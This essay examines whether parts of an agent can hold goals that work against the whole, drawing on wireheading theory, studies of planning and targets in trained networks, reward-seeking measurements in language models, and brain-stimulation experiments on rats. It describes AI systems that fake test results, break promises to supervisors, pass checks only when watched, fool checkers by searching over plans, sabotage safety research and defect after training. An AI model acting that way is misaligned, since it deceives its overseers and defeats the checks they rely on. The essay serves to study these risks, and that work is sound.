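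Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs. Their agents are ideal planners that no computer could run and that have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. A real reward circuit needs some other way to find its opportunity. If the signal comes from pressing one lever, the animal can press it by accident and learn to repeat the action. Suppose instead that the signal requires ten correct actions in a row, with four possible actions at each step. Random attempts would succeed about once in a million, while a circuit with a good model of its surroundings could work out the sequence in advance.

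The circuit can also raise its signal in several ways. It could alter the mechanism that produces the signal, or give that mechanism false information, such as the taste of a sweetener. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because protecting the mechanism doesn't guarantee that its information is true. The circuit could also steer the animal to wherever the signal comes most often, which involves no deception but may still cause the animal to starve.

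What a reward-seeking part does after it has secured its signal depends on how far ahead it looks. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's code, an agent with a delusion box may behave exactly like one that wants only to survive, because the box already guarantees its reward and it has only its own survival left to protect. In Redwood Research's milder picture, many reward-seeking AI systems would care only about the reward for the current task, which would be easy to provide, and one copy would readily report another if that earned it reward. A part like that has less reason to fight for its future. But it would still do good work only where someone might check, which is enough to mislead an agent that relies on it.

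### When one part keeps the beliefs and another acts

In the two-part agent from MIRI's *Subsystem Alignment*, the acting part (the "instrumental subsystem") meets the first three conditions by design. It chooses actions for their effect on a score, the score depends on what the belief part (the "epistemic subsystem") believes, and its actions change what that part sees. Only a lack of ability can stop it from cheating. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and say it isn't particularly realistic to treat the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals.

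A simple calculation supports Shah's reply that the belief part should know what the acting part is doing. Suppose there is food in 20% of the places the animal visits. The belief part always sees food when it is there, and mistakenly sees it in 1% of the places where there is none. When it sees food, the probability that food is there is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 96%. If the acting part hangs a photograph of food in front of the animal's eyes without the belief part knowing, the belief part will be about 96% sure that food is there. But if the belief part knows about the photograph, it knows it would see food whether or not any was there. Seeing food is then no evidence of food, so the probability stays at 20%.

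Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes much the same remedy for the delusion box. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates its utility from the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and his satisfaction depends on this belief rather than on what he currently sees. A film of happy dogs wouldn't change it, because he knows he chose to watch a film. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

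A grid world in Everitt and colleagues' paper illustrates the problem and the remedy. An agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area and loses reward for each rock. It can see only four squares at a time, and it can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. If the reward depends on what the camera shows, the best plan is to cover all four squares with pictures and walk to the goal area. If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the pictures needn't help, because the agent saw where the real diamonds were before it added the pictures and can remove them later.

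But something still has to convert the beliefs into a reward. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may gain reward by forming beliefs that are wrongly scored as success. The belief part must also correctly represent what each action does. It may record that the acting part has turned a certain dial without representing that the dial controls the camera.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) responds to this kind of worry by arguing that an agent with a bad model of the world will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true of errors that an agent runs into by chance, but an acting part that benefits from errors will look for them. A belief part that is wrong about one action in 10,000 would rarely cause an accident, but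 that action might be the one the acting part needs.

A part is less likely to deceive the whole if both depend on the same information. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that plans from its own observations has a reason to keep them accurate. But if its reward comes from a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going.

### The map-maker

The part that forms the agent's beliefs could also be the one that cheats. Garrabrant's map-maker distorts the agent's picture of the world to gain control, then removes whatever is surprising from the world. It resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, except that their agent makes its own observations predictable rather than the world itself.

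The plan requires more than a desire for accuracy. Drawing false things on the map makes the map-maker less accurate at first, so it gains only if its score also counts future accuracy. It also has to know who reads the map and how a particular error would change what they do. If training judges each entry separately, against facts that are already settled, the map-maker has no reason to do any of this.

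Garrabrant makes a similar point in the comments on his post with Demski. He thinks nobody would build a part with the open-ended goal of making the map match the world. A designer would more likely ask for a map that is better than any slightly different map. But a search for parts that do well at this might find one with the open-ended goal, because the two goals lead to the same behaviour on a small scale. The part would try to change the world to fit the map only later, when it had more control. Garrabrant called the whole story unrealistic, and it does require an unlikely series of events: the search has to produce a part with long-term aims, the part has to understand the map's readers, and they have to give it more control because of what it drew.

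A belief part that controls some of the agent's actions can also do harm without deceiving anyone. David Manheim gives the example of a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour would injure or kill them. The car shouldn't try to find out, but a part of it that cares only about knowledge might.

### Planners and value functions

Many learning machines have a value function, which estimates how good a situation is, and a planner, which looks for actions that lead to situations with high estimates. The planner can mislead the rest of the machine without having a conflicting goal, because its search can find situations whose estimates are high only by mistake.

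Suppose an animal's value function rates predicted situations by how much food they contain, but counts plastic fruit as food. The animal could find an orchard, damage its own brain so that it always believes it has eaten, or raid a shop that sells plastic fruit. If the planner predicts the results correctly and rates them with the animal's current value function, brain damage gets a low rating because that future contains no food. Everitt and colleagues recommend rating plans this way as a defence against tampering. But it doesn't help with the plastic fruit, because the current value function already rates it too highly.

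The defence can also give the planner a reason to prevent changes to its value function, even corrections, if it expects its later choices to follow the altered function. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if its present value function would guide all its later choices, so it gains nothing by blocking a change.

Researchers disagree about how far a planner will exploit flaws in a value function. Some argue that any good planner will find them, because it searches for easy plans with very high ratings, and the flaws provide such plans. Others reply that a capable agent asks its planner for a way to get fruit, for example, rather than for the highest possible rating. Its experience with fruit leads it to think about orchards, and it wouldn't think of counterfeit fruit unless it went looking for it. It may also know that its judgement is unreliable in strange cases,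 and avoid plans that depend on such cases.

Whether a part can deceive the whole depends on how the parts fit together. If a machine generates thousands of plans and always takes the one with the highest rating, its planner will find a plan that fools the rating, such as one that leads to plastic fruit, if such a plan exists. No part of the machine has to intend this. The danger is smaller in an agent that controls what it asks of its planner, but something still has to recognise which cases are strange. People sometimes reach odd conclusions from ordinary values. Someone who cares about saving lives may decide to freeze people's heads in the hope of reviving them inside a computer, and would find it hard to tell whether this was a mistake.

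### Parts with narrow outputs

Nostalgebraist argues that a part which only chooses what to show a user could do little harm, and that a part is easier to contain than a whole agent because engineers control what its outputs influence and can limit them from outside. The second argument is good when someone can check every possible output. For example, if a part can answer only "yes" or "no" and both answers are acceptable, the part's goals don't matter.

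But the number of possible outputs grows quickly. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 items out of 20, and about 8 × 10^41 ways to do so ten times in a row. Engineers can make sure no single item is harmful, but they can't check every sequence.

A program that makes a sequence of recommendations can learn to use the early ones to make the later ones succeed more consistently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a program in a simulation from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) learned to do this by polarising users. The program used Q-learning, a common method of learning from trial and error.

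Suppose a program recommends items to a user who clicks on half of all ordinary items. The user clicks on only 30% of provocative items at first, but on 80% after seeing three of them. Over ten recommendations, ordinary items get 5 clicks on average, while provocative ones get 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5. A program that maximises total clicks will therefore recommend provocative items, but one that considers only the next click won't, because the user is less likely to click on the first provocative item than on an ordinary one.

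Both programs have the same narrow output but maximise different things, so limiting how far into the future a part's score extends can be as useful as limiting its outputs. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that the incentive to change the user's opinions also disappears if the changed opinions no longer affect the score. That was the reason for proposing to score a recommender on predicted clicks, which fails if engineers keep fitting the predictions to new data. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust a diagram of incentives only if none of the mechanisms it shows as fixed adapt.

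Nostalgebraist is right that limits on a part's outputs can make it harmless whatever its goal, but the width of the output channel is only a rough guide to how much harm the part can do. A thermostat's single switch could burn down a house if someone connected it to the wrong heater. The harm depends on what the channel controls and how often the part can use it.

### When one part outgrows another

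Several of these defences work only if one part is capable enough relative to another. The belief part has to understand how the acting part might deceive it, and the value function has to be accurate for every option the planner considers. A design is *robust to relative scale* if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable.

*Robustness to scale* describes a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. Suppose the checker catches 99% of bad plans. If the suggester makes honest mistakes, one bad plan in a hundred gets through. But if it wants a bad plan accepted and can predict the checker's verdicts, it can consider many and submit one that will pass. Even though the checker is no worse, the suggester's chance of finding such a plan rises from 63% if it considers 100 independent bad plans to 99% if it considers 500.

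Failures of this kind already occur in ordinary machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, two networks learn by competing: one learns to produce fakes, and the other learns to tell them from real examples. MIRI's essay points out that training can fail if one network gets too strong, because the contest then provides no useful signal to learn from. The essay concludes that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts without a strong account of why it will always be able to.

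One commenter on *Robustness to scale* was less worried, because he thought engineers can often measure how capable the parts are. His own scheme assumed only that one more step of training doesn't make a model much better. The reply was that the two parts may have different jobs. If a model's ability to suggest plans improves faster during training than its ability to check them, a small step can still open a gap between the two abilities. The commenter agreed that cases where the parts have different jobs are the interesting ones, and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough for them.

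Measuring the parts helps if the measurements are recent and cover the right abilities. A suggester and a checker that were well matched last year may no longer be well matched after both have improved.

### Why testing alone can't establish trust

One could watch a part for a long time, instead of comparing abilities, and trust it if it never does anything wrong. *Subsystem Alignment* explores the limits of this method with a simple problem. We need a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. We can run the program but can't understand its code.

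Shorter programs seem safer, since they have less room for a hidden exception. Some programs of length L print 1s forever, and others print 1s for a while and then a 0. Let BB(L) be the largest number of 1s that any program of the second kind prints before its first 0. To be certain that a program of length L is safe, we would have to watch it print BB(L) 1s.

BB is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The waits get so long because even a short instruction can take a very long time to carry out. For example, "Print a million 1s, then a 0" is short, and replacing "a million" with "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10" makes the instruction only slightly longer, but nobody could wait for the 0.

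Such programs matter even if they are rare. If every other program of length L were safe or failed at once, the average wait would still be BB(L) divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially, far too slowly to cancel out BB(L). Requiring the program to be fast doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can wait longer before it prints the 0.

This rules out certainty, but nobody is certain about other machines either. An owner who checks 300 random entries in an address book and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong, because if 1% were wrong, the check would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors. The owner also doesn't need the book to work forever. Engineers don't pick parts at random from all possible programs, so the longest possible wait is a poor guide to how a typical part behaves.

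But the owner's calculation assumes that the unchecked entries are like the checked ones. That is reasonable for an address book, which returns the same number whether or not someone is testing it, but not for a part that meets the four conditions and can recognise a test. The striker can pass whenever the coach is filming and shoot when the camera is off, so the coach won't discover this by filming more.

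Demski and Garrabrant describe a mesa-optimiser that knows how training selects it. It might do well to survive training, while looking for signs that training is over. Trainers could try to confuse it by repeatedly pretending that training had ended. But ordinary training aims at good average performance, and a part that fails once in 10,000 decisions has an excellent average. If the part can choose which decision to fail on, it can choose the one that matters most.

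The argument depends on the code being unreadable, because anyone who could understand the program could easily check whether it ever prints a 0.

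## Goals and planning found inside trained networks

Researchers can't yet read a large trained network the way a programmer reads code, but they can read parts of small ones. They usually combine two methods. A probe shows whether a network's internal activity contains certain information, such as the location of the goal square. But a network can contain information it never uses, so researchers also change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

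With these methods, researchers have found circuits that plan and circuits that represent a target. Other experiments have measured how strongly a whole model's behaviour depends on what it expects a grader to reward. These findings come from different networks, and together they don't show that any one network contains an inner agent. A planner may have no target of its own, like a car's route planner, which gets its destination from the driver. A target may guide simple reactions instead of a search. And a whole model can seek reward even if none of its parts is an agent.

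### Planning in Sokoban and chess

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play by trial and error, without building in a planner. The network solved more levels when the researchers let it run for a few extra steps before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

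In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network with 1.29 million weights. It often walked in circles before a difficult part of a level, but did so less when given extra computing time, so circling seems to have given it more time to compute. Probes could predict the network's future moves from its internal activity, and the researchers could control what it did next by using the same probes to edit that activity.

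In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself inside the network. For every square of the warehouse, their probes predicted the side from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the route the network was going to take. The researchers then wrote a different route into the network's activity. In levels with a short route and a long one, the network usually took the long one when they wrote it in. During training, the map appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing steps.

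Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. The strength of the activity along a path works like an estimate of the path's value, and weaker paths die out. This is recognisably a search, but the network has no central place where it compares complete plans. It handles each box separately, and each of its layers has its own version of the plan.

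The Sokoban network comes close to a mesa-optimiser because it runs its own search. As far as these experiments show, though, it searches for what training rewarded. They also show that the search is spread through the whole network, which makes it hard to separate out a planning part and identify its goal.

There is similar evidence from a stronger player, the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which, like AlphaGo, combines a policy network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, on puzzles that a weaker network got wrong. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it on a square that a piece would reach only later in the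 best line did unusual damage to the network's choice of first move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

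This complicates the earlier description of AlphaGo's policy network as only reacting to the current position. The description is accurate for the network's inputs and outputs, but it also fits Leela's network, which looks ahead while computing a single move. An observer can't tell from the moves alone whether a network looks ahead.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports planning in a less artificial task. The networks had to explore an unfamiliar area, remember where food was and survive. They developed a memory for food patches and a form of planning that the researchers could detect only with tools borrowed from neuroscience, not from a score for finding food. The two arose together in the same network, though no one had designed either as a separate part.

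### A target that researchers could move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of a goal inside a network, examined a network that steered a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

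Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers, a bit like an image of the maze, that is bright where the network has detected something. By brightening a spot with no cheese in one of these channels, they could draw the mouse towards it. The control was only partial. The network had several copies of the cheese's location, and some places attracted the mouse much more easily than others.

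The edit shows that the network's behaviour depends on a represented target, but not that the network compares routes to it. A rule such as "at each junction, prefer the side where the channel is bright" might produce much of the same behaviour. The Sokoban studies provide evidence of search, but in a different network.

One could also describe the maze network as two subagents, one with the goal of reaching the cheese and one with the goal of reaching the corner, that take turns controlling its moves. Mini and colleagues say that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. But we have already seen how easy it is to divide a system into imaginary subagents. To support the description, someone would have to find separate circuits for the two goals and show that removing one leaves the other working. The eleven channels provide at most half of this evidence, because they track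 only the cheese.

Arghal and colleagues found a rough map inside a language model. This is weaker evidence that the model represents a target, because it rests mainly on the model's moves fitting the map.

### Models that follow the grader

Reward-seeking concerns what a whole model aims at. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from the older problem of *reward-hacking*, which means getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend.

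| | Reasons about what will be rewarded | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Does something unintended** | Writes code that fakes its test results, because it expects this to score well | A boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points |
| **Does what was intended** | Doesn't fake the results, because it expects the grader to notice | Simply solves the task |

The boat resembles the entries that survived in the phone's memory because they got called. Selection favoured its behaviour, and it has no concept of a grader. The model that behaves well because it expects to be caught is more worrying, since it may stop when it thinks nobody is checking.

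A model that aims to please its grader is hard to tell from an honest one because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Telling a model what its grader likes isn't enough to separate them, because the model may treat the message as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoid this problem by changing what the model has learned instead of what it reads in the prompt. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they generate thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that present an invented fact as true, then continue training the model on them. The documents describe only what somebody prefers or rewards, not how AI models respond,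 so the model can't just copy behavior described in them.

Changing one of a model's beliefs at a time isn't enough to identify its goal. If a model starts using a certain coding style after learning that the grader likes it, the model may still be trying to please users, having concluded that they like the style too. In an early experiment, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

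The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers some feature f and that another authority D, such as the users, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the proportion of outputs with the feature, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A model scores 1 if it always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the other authority, and 0 if it ignores both. To compare across tasks, the researchers use the logarithm of the odds instead of the proportion, so that features that start out very common or very rare don't distort the result.

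They applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Some of the features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late in the run. The gap stayed comparatively flat when neither authority was the grader, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

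The most striking results come from an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. For one copy of the model, the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; for the other, they had said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs each.

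| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early version's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewards finishing as when it believed the grader rewards honesty. The late version's odds were about 68 times as high. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, and nearly all of the gap came from learning that it rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all discussed honesty, so the gap between the copies matters more than either figure alone.

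To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps matched whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary model. Kimi K2.5, also trained to cheat, changed much less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had picked up the habit less thoroughly.

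Højmark and colleagues' experiment is one of the closest things yet to a causal test of goals in a large model. Kenton and colleagues would change what an action leads to and see whether the system adapts. Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model has learned about an action's consequences, which works even if the model gets no reward during the test. But their experiment doesn't separate goals from means. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid retraining that would change some other goal, and they deliberately count both as reward-seeking. To tell the two apart, someone would have to convince a model that the grader's approval no longer affects anything else, and see whether it still seeks approval.

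The result also doesn't show where in the model this tendency lies. The paper cites evidence from Anthropic that goes a little further. Probes showed that the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 differs in environments that are easier to exploit for reward. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This links a representation to behaviour, much as in the maze network. It doesn't show that the representation belongs to a part with its own goal, because the whole model could be using it.

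Meinke, who worked on the study, thinks reward-seeking is now common across models. He cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that training surely never rewarded that exact action, so the models must have taken it in pursuit of reward. That is plausible, but an incident leaves more room for other explanations than a controlled comparison does. The effect also didn't appear when vigji tried the study's comparison on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

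### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to measure the training pressures that could make reward-seeking grow in one model and not in another. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, treats a tendency such as reasoning about the grader as a trait, and describes quantitatively which pressures make it more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

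Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among a number of environments, and each reward strengthens whatever strategy earned it. Training can strengthen a trick that works in only one environment at most 100 times if there are 10 environments, and at most 10 times if there are 100. Working out what the grader will reward may help in every environment, so training can strengthen that strategy up to 1,000 times in either case.

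The general strategy can therefore win even if the model rarely uses it at first. *Physics of RL* describes this as a scaling law. In its toy model, the boundary between training that produces reward-seeking and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line when the variety of training is plotted against the initial probability of reasoning about reward, with both axes logarithmic. Each time that probability falls to a tenth, the variety of training must increase by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to still win.

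But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over it. The two strategies score differently only when the grader rewards something the user didn't want. If that happens in 20 of 1,000 rounds, the reward-seeker has an advantage in those 20 and the two are equal in the rest. Adding more environments with good graders won't remove that advantage. It also may not remove an existing reward-seeking tendency, because a competent reward-seeker scores full marks from good graders too.

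### Several voices in one model

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often seem to argue with themselves. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contained many more questions, objections and changes of perspective than that of ordinary chat models, and that the perspectives differed in personality and expertise. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature linked to surprise in conversation, one model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle roughly doubled. In another experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers began to reason more conversationally without being told to.

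The title recalls Minsky, but these voices are more like people than Minsky's switches are. An objector who says "wait, that can't be right" appears to have a view and to want something. Dennett's standard gives this impression some support, because a reader of such a debate may well predict the next objection by asking what the objector would say.

The voices do less well on the stricter tests. They all come from the same weights, and each has access to everything the others have written. Anything the model computed at an earlier word is fixed by the weights and the text up to that point, so no voice has a private memory that a Markov blanket could separate from what is outside it.

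Under the causal test, the voices would probably also count as one agent, like a person playing both sides of a chess game to find a good move. The test groups decisions that serve the same utility into one agent. Training rewards the final answer and strengthens everything in the chain of thought that led to it, so the objector and the proposer share the same reward. If training had rewarded the objector for winning arguments, it might count as a separate agent.

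A *persona* lasts longer than a voice in a debate. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the assistant that people talk to is a human-like character that the network plays and that training refines. Anthropic uses this to explain why teaching its model Claude to cheat at coding also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. In this explanation, the training taught Claude to play the sort of character who cheats, and such a character does other bad things too.

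This makes the intentional stance useful for the persona, because ascribing traits to it predicts behaviour in situations unrelated to code. But a persona isn't obviously a part. While the network is enacting it, the persona chooses all the outputs, and there may be no other agent for it to deceive. The "Waluigi" theorems describe opposed characters as subagents with weights, but we can't tell from a weight in a formula whether the second character is doing anything while the first one speaks.

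### What looking inside can establish

When editing a representation changes a network's behaviour, that is good evidence that the network uses the representation, at least in the situations tested. Showing that a network has no hidden goal is much harder, because researchers probe for things they have already thought of, and the network may represent the same thing in several places, as the maze network did.

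Some attempts to find hidden objectives have succeeded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment shows that access helps, but this objective was put there on purpose, and one that arose by accident could be less clearly defined.

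The groups that do this work have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at breaking a network down into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

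The need to look inside networks is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's written reasoning also may not match what the model does. If part of a network did have its own goal, that goal might never appear in the text.

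The *Jacobian lens* translates a model's internal activity into text by estimating how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's later words, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into groups, makes a separate estimate for each and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. It reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, although they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. A tool like this might show that a model is thinking about its grader, but researchers would still have to change something and observe the effect to find out whether the model wants the grader's approval.

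In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one AI model on a very large number of experiments on another, so that the first can answer questions such as whether the second has an objective it wouldn't report when asked. The first model would have to turn each question into something testable and then produce the evidence, both in a way that people have good reason to trust. This is a research plan, and its first step runs into a recurring problem, which is that someone has to decide what counts as an objective before a model can look for one.

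Even a perfect account of the network could leave out much of the agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when developers turn a language model into an agent, they usually put its memory, permissions and rules for stopping or retrying in ordinary software around the network. The network affects the world only through text that this software can interpret. Such an agent's memory is a separate part with a clear boundary, and engineers can read it and limit what it controls. In a brain, memory, prediction and the control of movement are much more tightly connected, and no one designed the boundaries between them.

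## Brain circuits and genes as parts with interests

People often explain living things by what their parts want. They say that a reward circuit wants its signal, an anxious part of a person wants to avoid work, and a gene wants copies of itself in the next generation. Sometimes "wants" means that the part represents a target and steers towards it. It can also mean that learning or natural selection kept the part because of an effect it had, or it can just be a convenient way to describe the whole animal.

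### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Animals will work for a signal that brings them no food. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was new to brain surgery and missed the part of a rat's brain he was aiming for. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that when Olds switched on the current while the rat was in one corner of a table, it tended to return there. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of how an experimenter could then lead a rat almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for every step in the right direction.

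In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) put electrodes in various parts of 15 rats' brains and let the rats control the current. Each rat was placed in a box with a lever. For three hours a day, pressing the lever sent a current through the electrode, and for the next 30 minutes pressing it did nothing. Olds and Milner recorded whether the rat responded at least once in each 30-second interval. The figures below are from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a summary for school students.

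| Position of electrode | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The current seems to have rewarded the first five rats, made no difference to the sixth and punished the last two. With so few rats for each position, the exact percentages mean little.

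They also don't measure how fast the rats pressed, because one press in an interval counts the same as thirty. Olds's first rat in such a box pressed about once every five seconds. When he turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports rates of about 5,000 presses an hour with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. Once rats were used to the box, they pressed the pedal at most about five times an hour if it did nothing. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again.

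Olds also tested a rat that hadn't eaten for 24 hours. He put food at both ends of a T-shaped platform and gave the rat a shock to the brain halfway along one arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

To test whether the current only triggered a compulsive movement, Olds had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. On the first run of each day, before receiving any current that day, their average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They remembered where the pedal was and went to it. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet, and put up with more pain for the current than hungry rats did for food.

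The rat learns routes and puts up with hardship to get the current. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the stimulated cells do either. They respond to the current the same way whether it comes from a pedal, a maze or an experimenter's button. The rest of the animal finds the routes, and the circuit makes following them rewarding.

### Wanting without liking

These experiments led to the idea of a "pleasure centre" in the brain, and by the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced the pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain why they gave up this view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward areas never chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward. But when researchers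 put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" a reward but not for liking it. They use quotation marks because this kind of wanting can be unconscious. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were trying both buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, suggests that the old reward electrodes may have produced "wanting" with little pleasure.

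Some evidence suggests that wanting and liking are closely linked. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* notes that drugs that block dopamine make rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as diluting it does, which suggests that the rats enjoy the sugar less. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting and liking normally go together, and that the exceptions often involve drugs or other interference with the dopamine system. That may be true in everyday life, but if interference can change one without the other, the two must depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

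It's also unclear whether the "wanting" system has any particular target. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who received electrical stimulation deep in her brain, along with a drug that raises dopamine. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time, her urges narrowed to a shopping addiction. One patient isn't enough evidence to decide the question, but her case is consistent with a system that has no targets of its own and adds urgency to whatever targets the rest of the brain has learned.

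### Which part of the brain is the agent?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of how these circuits fit together, which he presents as his own view and not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that genes largely specify. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, has to learn everything it knows. They make decisions together:

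1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat that sweet."
2. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors assess the thought. One might predict a sweet taste, and another goosebumps.
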